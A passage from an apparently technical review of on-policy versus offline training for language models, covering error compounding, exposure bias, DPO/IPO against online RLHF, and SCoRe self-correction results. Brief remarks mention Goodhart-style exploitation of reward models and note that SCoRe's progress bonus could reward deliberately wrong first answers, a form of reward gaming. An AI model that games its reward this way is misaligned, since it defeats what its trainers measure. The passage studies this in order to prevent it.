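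Rohatgi and colleagues prove that changing the per-token loss cannot remove this problem in general. In the worst case, any method that adds up token-level losses amplifies the unavoidable error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to H. The result also covers some interactive methods, including the early one that trains a separate policy for each step. But their worst case has an unavoidable error of 2⁻ᴴ and no parameter sharing, so it does not show that real language models amplify error this much.

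They also show that the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the amplification. A different estimator compares how likely two candidate models are to produce each complete response, and limits how much any one response can count. In the example, the rare notation could no longer outweigh the ordinary solutions, and the estimator would select A. This estimator uses only the teacher's data, but it is hard to compute because it has to search over pairs of models. Even for simple linear sequence models, no efficient algorithm can keep the amplification from growing substantially with H if a standard cryptographic conjecture is true. Poor performance by a small student therefore doesn't prove that its training data lacked something that on-policy data would supply, since the training method may have been unable to use adequate data.

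### What interaction can still add

But a learner may not need to match the teacher as closely as possible. Foster and colleagues give an example with only two steps, in which the expert's first action is random and follows a very complicated pattern. A clone has to learn that pattern, which can take arbitrarily many demonstrations. An interactive learner such as DAgger can choose a poor first action and learn from the expert how to correct it at the second step. The correction is simple, so DAgger needs only a few episodes. Its advantage comes from replacing a policy that is hard to represent with one that is easy to represent, not from a long horizon.

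In another of their examples, an interactive learner quickly succeeds when it also receives information about the cost of each action, as in AggreVaTe. The same information does not help when it is attached to the expert's own trajectories, and an interactive learner that sees only the expert's actions also fails. This example shows that, in theory, both mixed cells in the earlier table could perform poorly because neither ingredient works without the other.

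On-policy data can also be too narrow. In a third construction, one state reveals which of two policies the expert is following, but neither the expert nor a learner using DAgger ever visits it. A learner that deliberately explores can identify the policy in a few episodes. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived, but the examples show that a theorem about horizon cannot by itself rule out the data-source explanation, because the learner's own states can be useful for reasons other than horizon.

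### Quadratic, linear or exponential?

Some recent work on language models still relies on quadratic growth. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, claim that the divergence between a student's and a teacher's complete responses can grow with the square of the response length L. They measure divergence by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any event, such as a correct final answer. They assume that on the teacher's prefixes, the total variation at each step is at most ε on average.

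That assumption already implies a linear bound. Let the student and the teacher write side by side, choosing the same next step as often as their probabilities allow. As long as they have agreed, the prefix is one the teacher could have written, so the chance that they first disagree at any given step is at most ε. The chance that they disagree anywhere is at most Lε, and total variation cannot exceed it:

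$$\mathrm{TV}(p_T,p_S) \le L\varepsilon.$$

Wang, Yan and colleagues instead add up the divergences on the student's prefixes. The sum is a valid but loose upper bound on the total variation, because after an early mistake every later term can be as large as 1, and the sum can grow in proportion to L²ε. They then treat this upper bound as a lower bound, which it cannot be. With ε = 0.001 and L = 100, L²ε is 10, but the total variation is at most 0.1 and can never exceed 1 in any case.

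Quadratic growth therefore occurs only when costs add up over steps. Rohatgi and colleagues explain that with a single reward between 0 and 1 for the final answer, the most the student can lose equals the total variation. This agrees with the linear bound from the previous section.

A more popular argument predicts that the chance of a correct response decays exponentially with length. It applies the previous section's calculation, in which any error permanently spoils the result, to real text. If each token independently has probability e of being wrong, a response of H tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ᴴ, which is 37% for 1,000 tokens and e = 0.001. Rohatgi and colleagues cite Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of large language models, among those who have speculated that error amplification is a fundamental limitation of next-token prediction.

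The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every token matters and that the model never repairs an error, and both assumptions are doubtful. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "bridges", where the next token must be exact, from "gardens", where several would do. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign can ruin a derivation, while replacing "excellent" with "great" usually changes little. If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens are bridges, the chance of success is 0.999²⁰, or 98%. If all 1,000 matter but the model repairs nine out of ten errors, the chance is about 90%.

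The rate e need not stay constant either. Under the conditions of the log-loss theorem, the same number of demonstrations gives the same limit on failure for long and short tasks, so the average error per token falls as the task gets longer. Even if the exponential formula were right, it would apply to every model that writes one token at a time, including those trained by reinforcement learning. It could help explain the gap only if imitation and reinforcement learning led to different values of e or different abilities to repair mistakes.

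### Measuring exposure bias

A language model is trained on prefixes from reference text but generates from prefixes it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In 2015 Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling as a remedy. During training, the model sometimes reads its own previous token instead of the correct one, but the target is still the next token of the reference text. After writing "17 × 6 = 112", the model would still learn to continue with "and 102 − 48", as if it had got the product right. In DAgger, the expert would choose a continuation that takes the mistake into account.

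It was unclear whether the problem was serious enough to need a remedy. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, using a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue both real text and its own text, then divided the quality of its continuations of real text by the quality of its continuations of its own. If errors compounded, this ratio should have been well above 1 and increased with the length of the prefix. Measured by BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences, it stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 words. When they shuffled the words of a real prefix, the ratio was 1.06 to 1.10, so the measure could detect damage. The model still wrote fairly good sentences after a shuffled prefix, an ability they call self-recovery.

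This is good evidence that fluency does not collapse as a model reads more of its own text, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning. A student that continues "17 × 6 = 112" with "and 112 − 48 = 64" is still fluent, but its answer is wrong because 17 × 6 is 102. He and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the model's next-word probabilities with the true ones, which they knew because they used another model as the source of "real" text. The effect was again small, around 1 or 2%. But the text was encyclopaedia articles, which have no final answer that one wrong word could make incorrect.

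Other early studies found that exposure bias did more damage. *Rethinking Exposure Bias In Language Modeling* (2019) reports that sentence completions got worse with longer prefixes, especially prefixes from data the model had not seen in training. He et al. object that comparing seen with unseen data measures ordinary generalization, because both kinds of prefix come from real text. In 2022 Arora et al. analysed text generation as imitation learning and concluded that exposure bias causes errors to accumulate and makes the text worse.

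Wang, Yan and colleagues recently studied a 4-billion-parameter student model that learns from a teacher model. They compared the student's next-token predictions after its own reasoning with its predictions after the teacher's reasoning, and found that the two diverged more as the text got longer. They attribute this to accumulating errors. But the predictions can also diverge without errors, because two correct solutions can continue with different words and drift further apart as they get longer. It is better to compare the student's predictions with the teacher's on the same prefix.

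Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues used such a measure, defining exposure bias as the student's average divergence from the teacher on the student's prefixes minus the same average on the teacher's prefixes. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, they compared training on the teacher's full probabilities with training on a mixture of those probabilities and single tokens sampled from the teacher. The student trained on the mixture matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's prefixes but more closely on its own, so its exposure bias was lower. They suggest that the sampled tokens help at bridges, where even a small probability on a wrong token is risky. The mismatch is therefore real and measurable in a modern model, but reducing it did not require on-policy data, because all the student's training prefixes came from the teacher.

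Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, found something similar with older, smaller models. They used a fixed dataset to train a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 student to match its teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final predictions. This reduced exposure bias relative to standard distillation at the response lengths they plotted. The student's average score for overlap with reference answers was 21.1, compared with 17.2 for standard distillation and 17.5, 17.9 and 21.3 for three on-policy methods. Combining this method with the best of those three raised the score to 21.9. On-policy data still seemed to add something, but a better signal on fixed data achieved most of the improvement.

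## Why do offline preference methods lose to online ones?

Offline preference training helps test the reward explanation because it has an evaluative signal but no on-policy data. If that signal were enough to close the gap, offline training should do as well as online reinforcement learning. Several research groups compared the two in 2024, and the offline methods usually did worse.

### Learning from a fixed set of pairs

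Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Researchers usually assume that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of the judge preferring y_w depends only on the difference between the two rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to the pairs. The policy then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the one it started from:

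$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither the reward model nor the new responses. The objective above has an exact solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). The reward of a response is therefore β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when two responses answer the same prompt. The policy can thus act as its own reward model, and training adjusts it until it ranks the pairs correctly. Write m for the margin between the two responses:

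$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

DPO minimizes log(1 + e^(−βm)), which keeps falling as the margin m grows. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) minimizes (βm − ½)², which reaches zero at a margin of 1/(2β) and penalizes any larger margin.

Suppose β is 0.1, so IPO's target margin is 5. For the prompt 17 × 6 − 48, the starting model writes the correct solution and the incorrect one, which ends in 64, with probability 0.1 each. The loss is zero when the correct solution is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the incorrect one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.0027 meet this condition, and so do 0.01 and 0.000067. With the smaller probabilities, the correct solution is a tenth as likely as it was before training, and 99% of the probability is on responses outside the pair.

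### The same preferences with different samples

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) compared online and offline training with the same IPO loss, changing only where the responses came from. The offline run used pairs from a fixed dataset. The online run sampled two responses from the current policy at each step, and a preference model picked the better one. The preference model had learned from the same fixed dataset, so the online run received no extra outside judgements. An online advantage is therefore more surprising here than in a game, where the environment gives the true score of every new attempt.

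The experiments covered four datasets: summaries from OpenAI, helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic, and votes between pairs of chatbot answers from the website Chat Arena. An 11-billion-parameter model replaced the human judges. It relabelled all the original pairs and later measured how often each trained policy beat a fixed baseline. The policies and the online run's preference model each had 770 million parameters. All policies started from a model fine-tuned on both the preferred and the rejected responses.

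Tang and colleagues measured how far training had moved each policy by its KL divergence from the starting model. They treated this divergence as a budget and compared the runs at equal values. As it increased, win rates in both runs rose and then fell. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it is a target. The preference model and the finite dataset are both imperfect substitutes for the judge, and long training exploits their flaws.

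At a given KL divergence, the online policy generally won more often, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness, and smaller for Chat Arena and harmlessness. Poor tuning of the offline policy is unlikely to explain the difference, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for it, but only one configuration for the online policy. They did not equalize compute, and online training uses more.

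### Shuffling the online run's data

One possible reason for the gap is coverage. The online run trains on responses from every successive version of the policy, and these may be more varied than a fixed dataset. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the online run's responses and the preference model's labels, then used them as an offline dataset. Training on this dataset in its original order reproduced the online run apart from small numerical differences, because the starting model, the loss and the sequence of examples were all the same.

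They then shuffled the examples. The prompts, responses and labels were unchanged, so coverage was identical, but at each step the policy trained on pairs from earlier or later versions of itself. Except on Chat Arena, these runs did little better than offline training on the original pairs, leaving most of the gap with online training. A little shuffling did no harm, but more of it lowered performance, so the pairs had to be close to what the policy was currently generating.

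On Chat Arena, training on the shuffled data came much closer to the online result. For that dataset, the choice of responses seems to have mattered more than when they appeared in training.

### Better responses and better classifiers

Replacing the original responses with better ones did not close the gap between offline and online training. To test whether the original responses were too poor, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, write both responses in every pair. The model trained offline on these pairs was only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the policy that wrote them. According to the theory behind IPO, it should have been better than that policy. But the theory assumes that the data could contain any possible response, and in practice a trained policy writes only a small fraction of them.

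A contrastive loss such as IPO also depends only on the difference between the two responses. Suppose both responses solve 17 × 6 − 48 correctly and the judge prefers the shorter one. A student that writes "17 × 6 = 112" could learn from this pair that shorter is better, without learning to multiply. SFT on the same responses would train it to write "102".

Another hypothesis was that offline policies did worse because they were poor at identifying the better response in each pair. The separate preference model classified about 70 to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%, perhaps because judging a response is easier than writing one. But the offline policies that classified pairs more accurately did not tend to write better responses. The online policies ranked slightly fewer than half of the original pairs correctly and still wrote better responses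 than the offline policies.

The preference model nonetheless confounds the basic comparison, because only the online run learned from a separate classifier, one that was more accurate than the offline policy. The shuffled runs largely address this problem, since they used the preference model's labels too and still did worse than the online run, which label quality cannot explain. Ordinary offline training didn't have worse labels either, because its labels came directly from the 11-billion-parameter judge, which the preference model could only approximate. If the preference model contributed to the online result, it probably did so by labeling responses that the policy was generating at the time.

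### When the loss only imitates

Next, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain SFT on the better response of each pair, using three of the datasets. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on two of them. On the third, Chat Arena, the two performed about equally, with offline training slightly ahead at high KL. But training on the shuffled data now nearly matched online training at the KL values these runs reached.

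Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is pivotal, but this result narrows that conclusion. The timing of the data mattered much more for a loss that compares two responses than for a loss that copies one. Under SFT, the advantage of online training came mostly from which responses were in the data. This supports a weaker form of the data-source explanation, in which a learner benefits from training on its own responses even if it did not generate them recently.

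Even this weaker form is uncertain. The shuffled dataset includes responses from later, better versions of the policy, and the preference model had selected the better response in each pair. SFT might have done just as well with equally good responses from an unrelated model. The experiment did not test this, so it cannot separate the effect of who wrote the responses from the effect of their quality. Shuffled online data is also not a practical substitute for online training, because producing it requires running the online training first.

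### Larger policies and closer pairs

Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters on three datasets, keeping the 770-million-parameter preference model. On two of the datasets, the difference between online training and training on shuffled data shrank substantially as the policies grew. The difference between online and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly, and it was unclear whether it would disappear. The third dataset, Chat Arena, showed no clear trend. Larger models may therefore be less sensitive to the order of the data, but these policies were small even by the standards of 2024.

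Finally, they looked for a fixed dataset that would work better. Some pairs combined a response from the starting model with one from the online policy after 800 training steps. In others, both responses came from the online policy after 800 or 4,000 steps. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked best. A large difference in quality within a pair was not enough if both responses were far from what the starting model would write. The original dataset was also hard to beat, probably because SFT had already taught the starting model to write similar responses.

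This finding suggests a reason offline training works at all. Pairs from the starting model are on-policy at first, so the early improvements are reliable, but they become less relevant as the policy changes.

### Where the probability goes

In the example with the target margin of 5, IPO could reach zero loss while making the correct solution rarer. In Tang and colleagues' IPO runs, the preferred responses in the original dataset did become less likely during training, and the decline was steepest offline. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found a similar decline when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with DPO. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a different dataset, DPO made the preferred responses more likely. They suggest this was because the responses in each pair came from models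 of different ability and were easier to tell apart.

If both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) illustrates the danger with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. DPO can minimize its loss by giving the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, even though the dataset doesn't include the third. PPO cannot produce this result, because its KL penalty is infinite for any model that writes a response the reference model never writes.

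This example is extreme. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that constructions of this kind allow arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward and assume a judge who never wavers between two responses. Their own analysis drops both assumptions and still finds that DPO can fail. The result depends on how well the reference model covers the policies that training might produce. For DPO to have a guarantee, there must be a constant C such that

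$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

for every policy π under consideration, every prompt and every response. This is global coverage, and it resembles the coverage factor that Spencer and colleagues used for cloning. If π could be any policy at all, the condition would be hopeless for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so the reference model must give at least one of them a probability below 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. A policy that always wrote that response would need C to be more than 10⁴⁷⁰. Real models generalize between similar responses, which makes the problem less severe. Song and colleagues show that this generalization can even lead DPO to good responses that its dataset lacks.

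Online RLHF needs only local coverage, which requires the same condition only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. It can keep the policy within this range because reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses, so it can estimate the KL by sampling new responses during training and keep it low. Offline DPO starts from the same KL-penalized objective but never checks what the policy writes outside its training pairs, and Song and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's KL can be infinite. The online guarantee is also limited, because a policy with low KL can still make a few responses far more likely than they were under the reference model.

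Tang and colleagues' rejection of the coverage hypothesis is compatible with this theory. Their online and shuffled datasets covered the same responses, but neither covered every response the policy might later produce. In an online run, a bad response that becomes likely soon appears in the samples, and the preference model can penalize it. The shuffled data contain the bad responses from the original online run, which may differ from those of the policy now in training.

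Song and colleagues used their analysis to design HyPO, a hybrid method that applies the DPO loss to fixed pairs and uses fresh responses only to keep the KL low. In their experiments, it did better than DPO on summarization and general chat. This result directly supports the data-source explanation, because no judge or reward model scored the fresh responses. All the information about which responses were better came from the fixed dataset, and the fresh responses helped by showing where the policy had drifted.

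### When fresh responses add little

Tajwar and colleagues studied when on-policy data is worth collecting, using artificial tasks in which the reward depended on response length. In one task, shorter responses were always better, but the reference model rarely wrote very short ones. In another, the ideal length was 203, the average in the dataset, so the reference model already wrote good responses. Training on more recent samples helped when the best responses were rare but made almost no difference when they were common. It helped even more when very short responses were best and the preference data differed from the reference model's usual output.

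These experiments also separated the effect of the data's source from that of another feature of reinforcement learning, making bad responses less likely. Offline DPO does this, but SFT on preferred responses does not. Offline DPO did about as well as SFT when the best responses were common and better when they were rare. In the rare case, DPO on fresh, on-policy pairs did better still. On-policy data and learning from bad responses therefore each helped, and their benefits added up.

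However, DPO does not always match PPO even when it trains on fresh pairs. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to put safety before helpfulness, starting each method below from a model fine-tuned on safe responses. Offline DPO gave safe answers 71.8% of the time. Iterative DPO, in which the model writes new pairs for each round of training and a reward model labels them, reached 99.9% after four rounds, compared with 99.6% for PPO. But iterative DPO scored −2.96 for helpfulness relative to an existing safety-trained model, while PPO scored +4.47. Offline DPO also achieved much of the safety gain without fresh responses, reaching 95.8% when Xu and colleagues removed the pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe.

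Iterative DPO did worse than SFT on programming problems. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and automatic tests identified the correct ones. The table shows Pass@5 for a 34-billion-parameter model on the APPS benchmark.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

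The tests were almost perfectly reliable, so bad labels are not a good explanation. But the pairs were only partly on-policy. When none of the five programs worked, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. On hard problems, the pair would then contain the model's own failed program and code it might never have written.

The results were worse on CodeContests, a harder benchmark. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and ten that passed the public tests were then run on the hidden tests. SFT solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2%, and DPO on fixed pairs none. After one pass over the data, the DPO model often wrote meaningless code. PPO depended heavily on its settings. On the introductory APPS problems, a basic version with small batches scored 18.0%, less than half as much as SFT. Fresh data therefore does not guarantee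 success, but these comparisons cannot isolate its effect, because iterative DPO and PPO differ in their losses and in how often they collect new data.

### How fresh must the data be?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly varied the freshness of the training responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses written by a separate copy of the model, which they synchronized with the model in training after every s updates. Training is fully online when s = 1 and semi-online when s is larger. In offline training, the copy is never synchronized, so all the responses come from the starting model.

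This design avoids the main confound in Tang and colleagues' basic comparison because the same judge labels the responses at every value of s. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with a reference answer. For general chatbot requests, which have no single correct answer, a reward model scored the responses. The table gives accuracy on three mathematics tests and scores on two tests of chat responses, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, both judged by an older version of GPT-4.

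| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
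| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on the mathematics tests and AlpacaEval, and about a quarter on Arena-Hard. The starting model had written all the offline responses, so the gap comes from continuing to train on an earlier version's responses rather than from using another source's data.

The responses did not have to be very new, though. On mathematics, synchronizing every 100 updates worked as well as synchronizing after each one, and the differences between the online and semi-online runs were within the margin of error. GRPO, which uses a different loss, also reached similar accuracy with fully online data. With reasonably fresh data, the choice between these two losses mattered less than the choice between offline and online training.

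Delay harmed training more on chat responses. With s = 100, training was too unstable to use. Synchronizing every ten updates (s = 10) usually came close to fully online training (s = 1), but when GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard, the model scored 43.0 with s = 10, 49.8 with s = 5 and 50.4 with s = 1. The difference between 43.0 and 50.4 is larger than the reported uncertainty. The reward model tended to score long responses higher, and responses generally became longer during online and semi-online training. AlpacaEval corrects for length, so longer responses are unlikely to account for the whole advantage of these methods.

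Fresh data also cannot make up for a reward that measures the wrong thing. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with online DPO on chat requests alone, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. The current model generated every response, but training on the reward model's scores did not preserve the ability to solve math problems.

The number of updates since a response was generated is only a rough measure of how stale it is. In one of Tajwar and colleagues' tasks, PPO learned more slowly when its samples were at most three updates old than when they were fresh. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, samples up to 99 updates old did not visibly harm the final result. One likely reason is that an update can change a policy a little or a lot, depending on the learning rate and the task. A better measure would be the divergence between the policy that generated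 the responses and the policy being trained, which Tajwar and colleagues tracked in a simplified problem.

Reusing a sample is also different from using an old one. In the task that favoured short responses, PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one. PPO compares each response's current probability with its probability when the policy generated it, and ignores the response if the two differ too much. SFT on the best of several samples has no such safeguard. It improved with two updates per batch but got worse with many more, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to the loss pulling the policy back towards its older version.

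It helps if training can tolerate older data, because writing responses is slow, especially for models that carry out long tasks with tools. With semi-online training, many machines can write responses in parallel while others update the model. Another way to use older data is off-policy actor-critic training, in which a second network learns from old data to predict future rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as largely unexplored for language models.

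## Why does training on examples of corrected mistakes fail to teach self-correction?

In the racing game, the cloned driver kept falling off the track because none of the demonstrations included a recovery. A simple remedy is to add recoveries, so that a student model is trained on "17 × 6 = 112" followed by a correction to 102. The dataset stays fixed and training is still ordinary SFT. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini models and found that it taught very little self-correction. They give two reasons. First, the mistakes in the dataset were not the ones the trained model went on to make, which fits the data-source explanation. Second, training led the model to stop changing its answers, even with on-policy data.

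### Two attempts without feedback

In the test, the model solves a problem and is then told that its solution might contain an error and that it should correct any error and rewrite the solution. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, and the model gets no hints or test results. If it first answered 64 to 17 × 6 − 48, it should change the answer to 54, but if it first answered 54, it should keep that answer. An answer checker scores responses during training but does not help the model in the test.

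To build the offline datasets, Kumar and colleagues collected many two-attempt traces from Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They turned these into training examples in two ways:

- **STaR**, a method that Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps only the traces in which the second attempt fixed a wrong first attempt, and fine-tunes the model on them. Kumar and colleagues ran three rounds of this.
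- **Pair-SFT**, adapted from a 2023 method by Welleck and colleagues, takes a wrong response and pairs it with a correct one, as if the second were a revision of the first. They ran one round.

Neither dataset has examples in which the model should leave its answer alone, so the researchers also made extended versions with pairs in which both responses were correct. The table gives results on 500 test problems. SCoRe is the researchers' own reinforcement learning method.

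| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Change (points) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, extended | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

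Without training, the model changed far more correct answers to wrong ones on its second attempt than wrong answers to correct ones. STaR widened this gap, while Pair-SFT prevented most of the changes from correct to wrong but fixed few additional answers.

The paper's main claim is that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The gain in corrections looks larger as a share of wrong first attempts, because SCoRe made fewer of them. SCoRe corrected 14.5% (29 of 200) and the untrained model 9.7% (23 of 237), although the paper's text gives 9.5% for the latter. Pair-SFT corrected 11.3% (27 of 238), so SCoRe's advantage over it here could be due to chance. SCoRe was 10.2 points more accurate than Pair-SFT after two attempts, but it was already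 7.6 points ahead after one.

The evidence for better repair is stronger in programming. Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train Gemini 1.0 Pro on short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark, then tested it on HumanEval, a different set of 164 problems. The model repaired 17% of its wrong programs before this training and 32% after it. Its net gain in accuracy between attempts rose from 3.0 to 12.2 percentage points.

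### Old mistakes and new ones

During Pair-SFT, Kumar and colleagues tracked how well the model corrected a fixed set of first attempts from the initial model and how well it corrected the first attempts it produced itself as it trained. The model got better at correcting the fixed attempts, with a slight improvement even on problems held out from training, but it got substantially worse at correcting its own.

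Pair-SFT left first-attempt accuracy almost unchanged, at 52.4% compared with 52.6%, so the model's weak self-correction probably has little to do with it solving the easier problems at the first attempt and leaving harder mistakes to fix. The Pair-SFT model in the table still repaired slightly more of its own answers than the untrained model did, which makes the final result less stark than the training curves.

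Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on traces it had generated itself. The traces were still not on-policy, because fine-tuning changed the model and its mistakes while the dataset stayed the same. Offline DPO had the same problem in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. *SAPO* (2026) reports a related effect in small models trained alongside a verifier that labels their reasoning steps. The labels had the fewest errors when the model and the verifier came from the same training round.

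The programming experiments also test the mismatch. In MBPP-R, a model repairs faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2. Pair-SFT raised the success rate on this task from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the Pair-SFT model revised its own programs on HumanEval, its success rate fell by 1.8 points between attempts, whereas the untrained model's rose by 3.0.

The two benchmarks differ in more than who wrote the faulty program. MBPP-R uses the same family of exercises as the training data, and all its programs are wrong, so the model never has to decide whether to make a change. HumanEval requires that decision, on less familiar problems. But poor judgement about when to edit cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of all problems that went from wrong to right also fell, from 7.9% to 4.3%. SCoRe did well despite the same change of benchmark.

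### Learning to leave the answer alone

Kumar and colleagues also measured how much the model changed its solution between attempts, using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution. After STaR or Pair-SFT, it often changed nothing, which they call "behaviour collapse". The collapse was most extreme with the extended Pair-SFT dataset, where no test answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

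On-policy data did not prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning with a reward for the second attempt, accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon tended to repeat its first answer.

The reward is the same whether the model corrects a mistake or avoids it. A model that answers 64 and then corrects it to 54 gets a reward of 1 for its second attempt, and so does a model that answers 54 twice. On the training problems, a large model can learn to answer correctly the first time and then repeat its answer. Self-correction matters more on new problems, where the first attempt is more likely to be wrong, but by then the model has had little practice at it.

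Changing who generates the data can therefore fix the mismatch between old and new mistakes but not the collapse. Kumar and colleagues also had to change the reward and the training procedure.

### SCoRe's two stages

In its first stage, SCoRe rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first attempt close to what the base model would write. The model can't raise its reward much by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to improve on that answer in the second attempt. This separates the two attempts before the main training begins.

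The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a progress bonus to the second. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two attempts, each 0 or 1, the second attempt earns

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, so changing 64 to 54 earns 11, repeating 54 earns 1, repeating 64 earns 0, and changing 54 to 64 earns −10. The large penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one fits the results on MATH, where most of the improvement came from avoiding such changes.

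A bonus this large could train a model to get its first answer wrong and then correct it. Answering 64 and then correcting it to 54 would receive a total reward of 11, while answering correctly both times would receive only 2. SCoRe avoids this incentive by using each attempt's reward to update only that attempt, so a wrong first answer gets no credit for the correction that follows.

Kumar and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method, again on MATH:

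| Version | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Both the first stage and the bonus contributed to the result. However, a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer once reached 61.8% without any revision, only 2.6 points below SCoRe's second attempt, which is a small gain for writing a second full solution. Self-correction looked more useful when Kumar and colleagues compared methods with the same budget of 32 solutions per problem. Sampling all 32 independently and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half the budget for first attempts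 and half for revisions raised it by 10.5.

The STaR version started from the same first stage as full SCoRe but ended six points lower. STaR used the reward only to select successful responses to copy, while SCoRe's reinforcement learning also penalized failures and drew new responses throughout training. The comparison therefore shows that the full method works better than repeated filtering and copying, but not whether fresher data caused the difference.

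SCoRe did not require every first attempt to be on-policy. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues also had the current model revise first attempts from the untrained model. This could help substantially when training data were limited, perhaps because it gave the model a wider range of mistakes to practise on.

### Do long reasoning traces teach correction?

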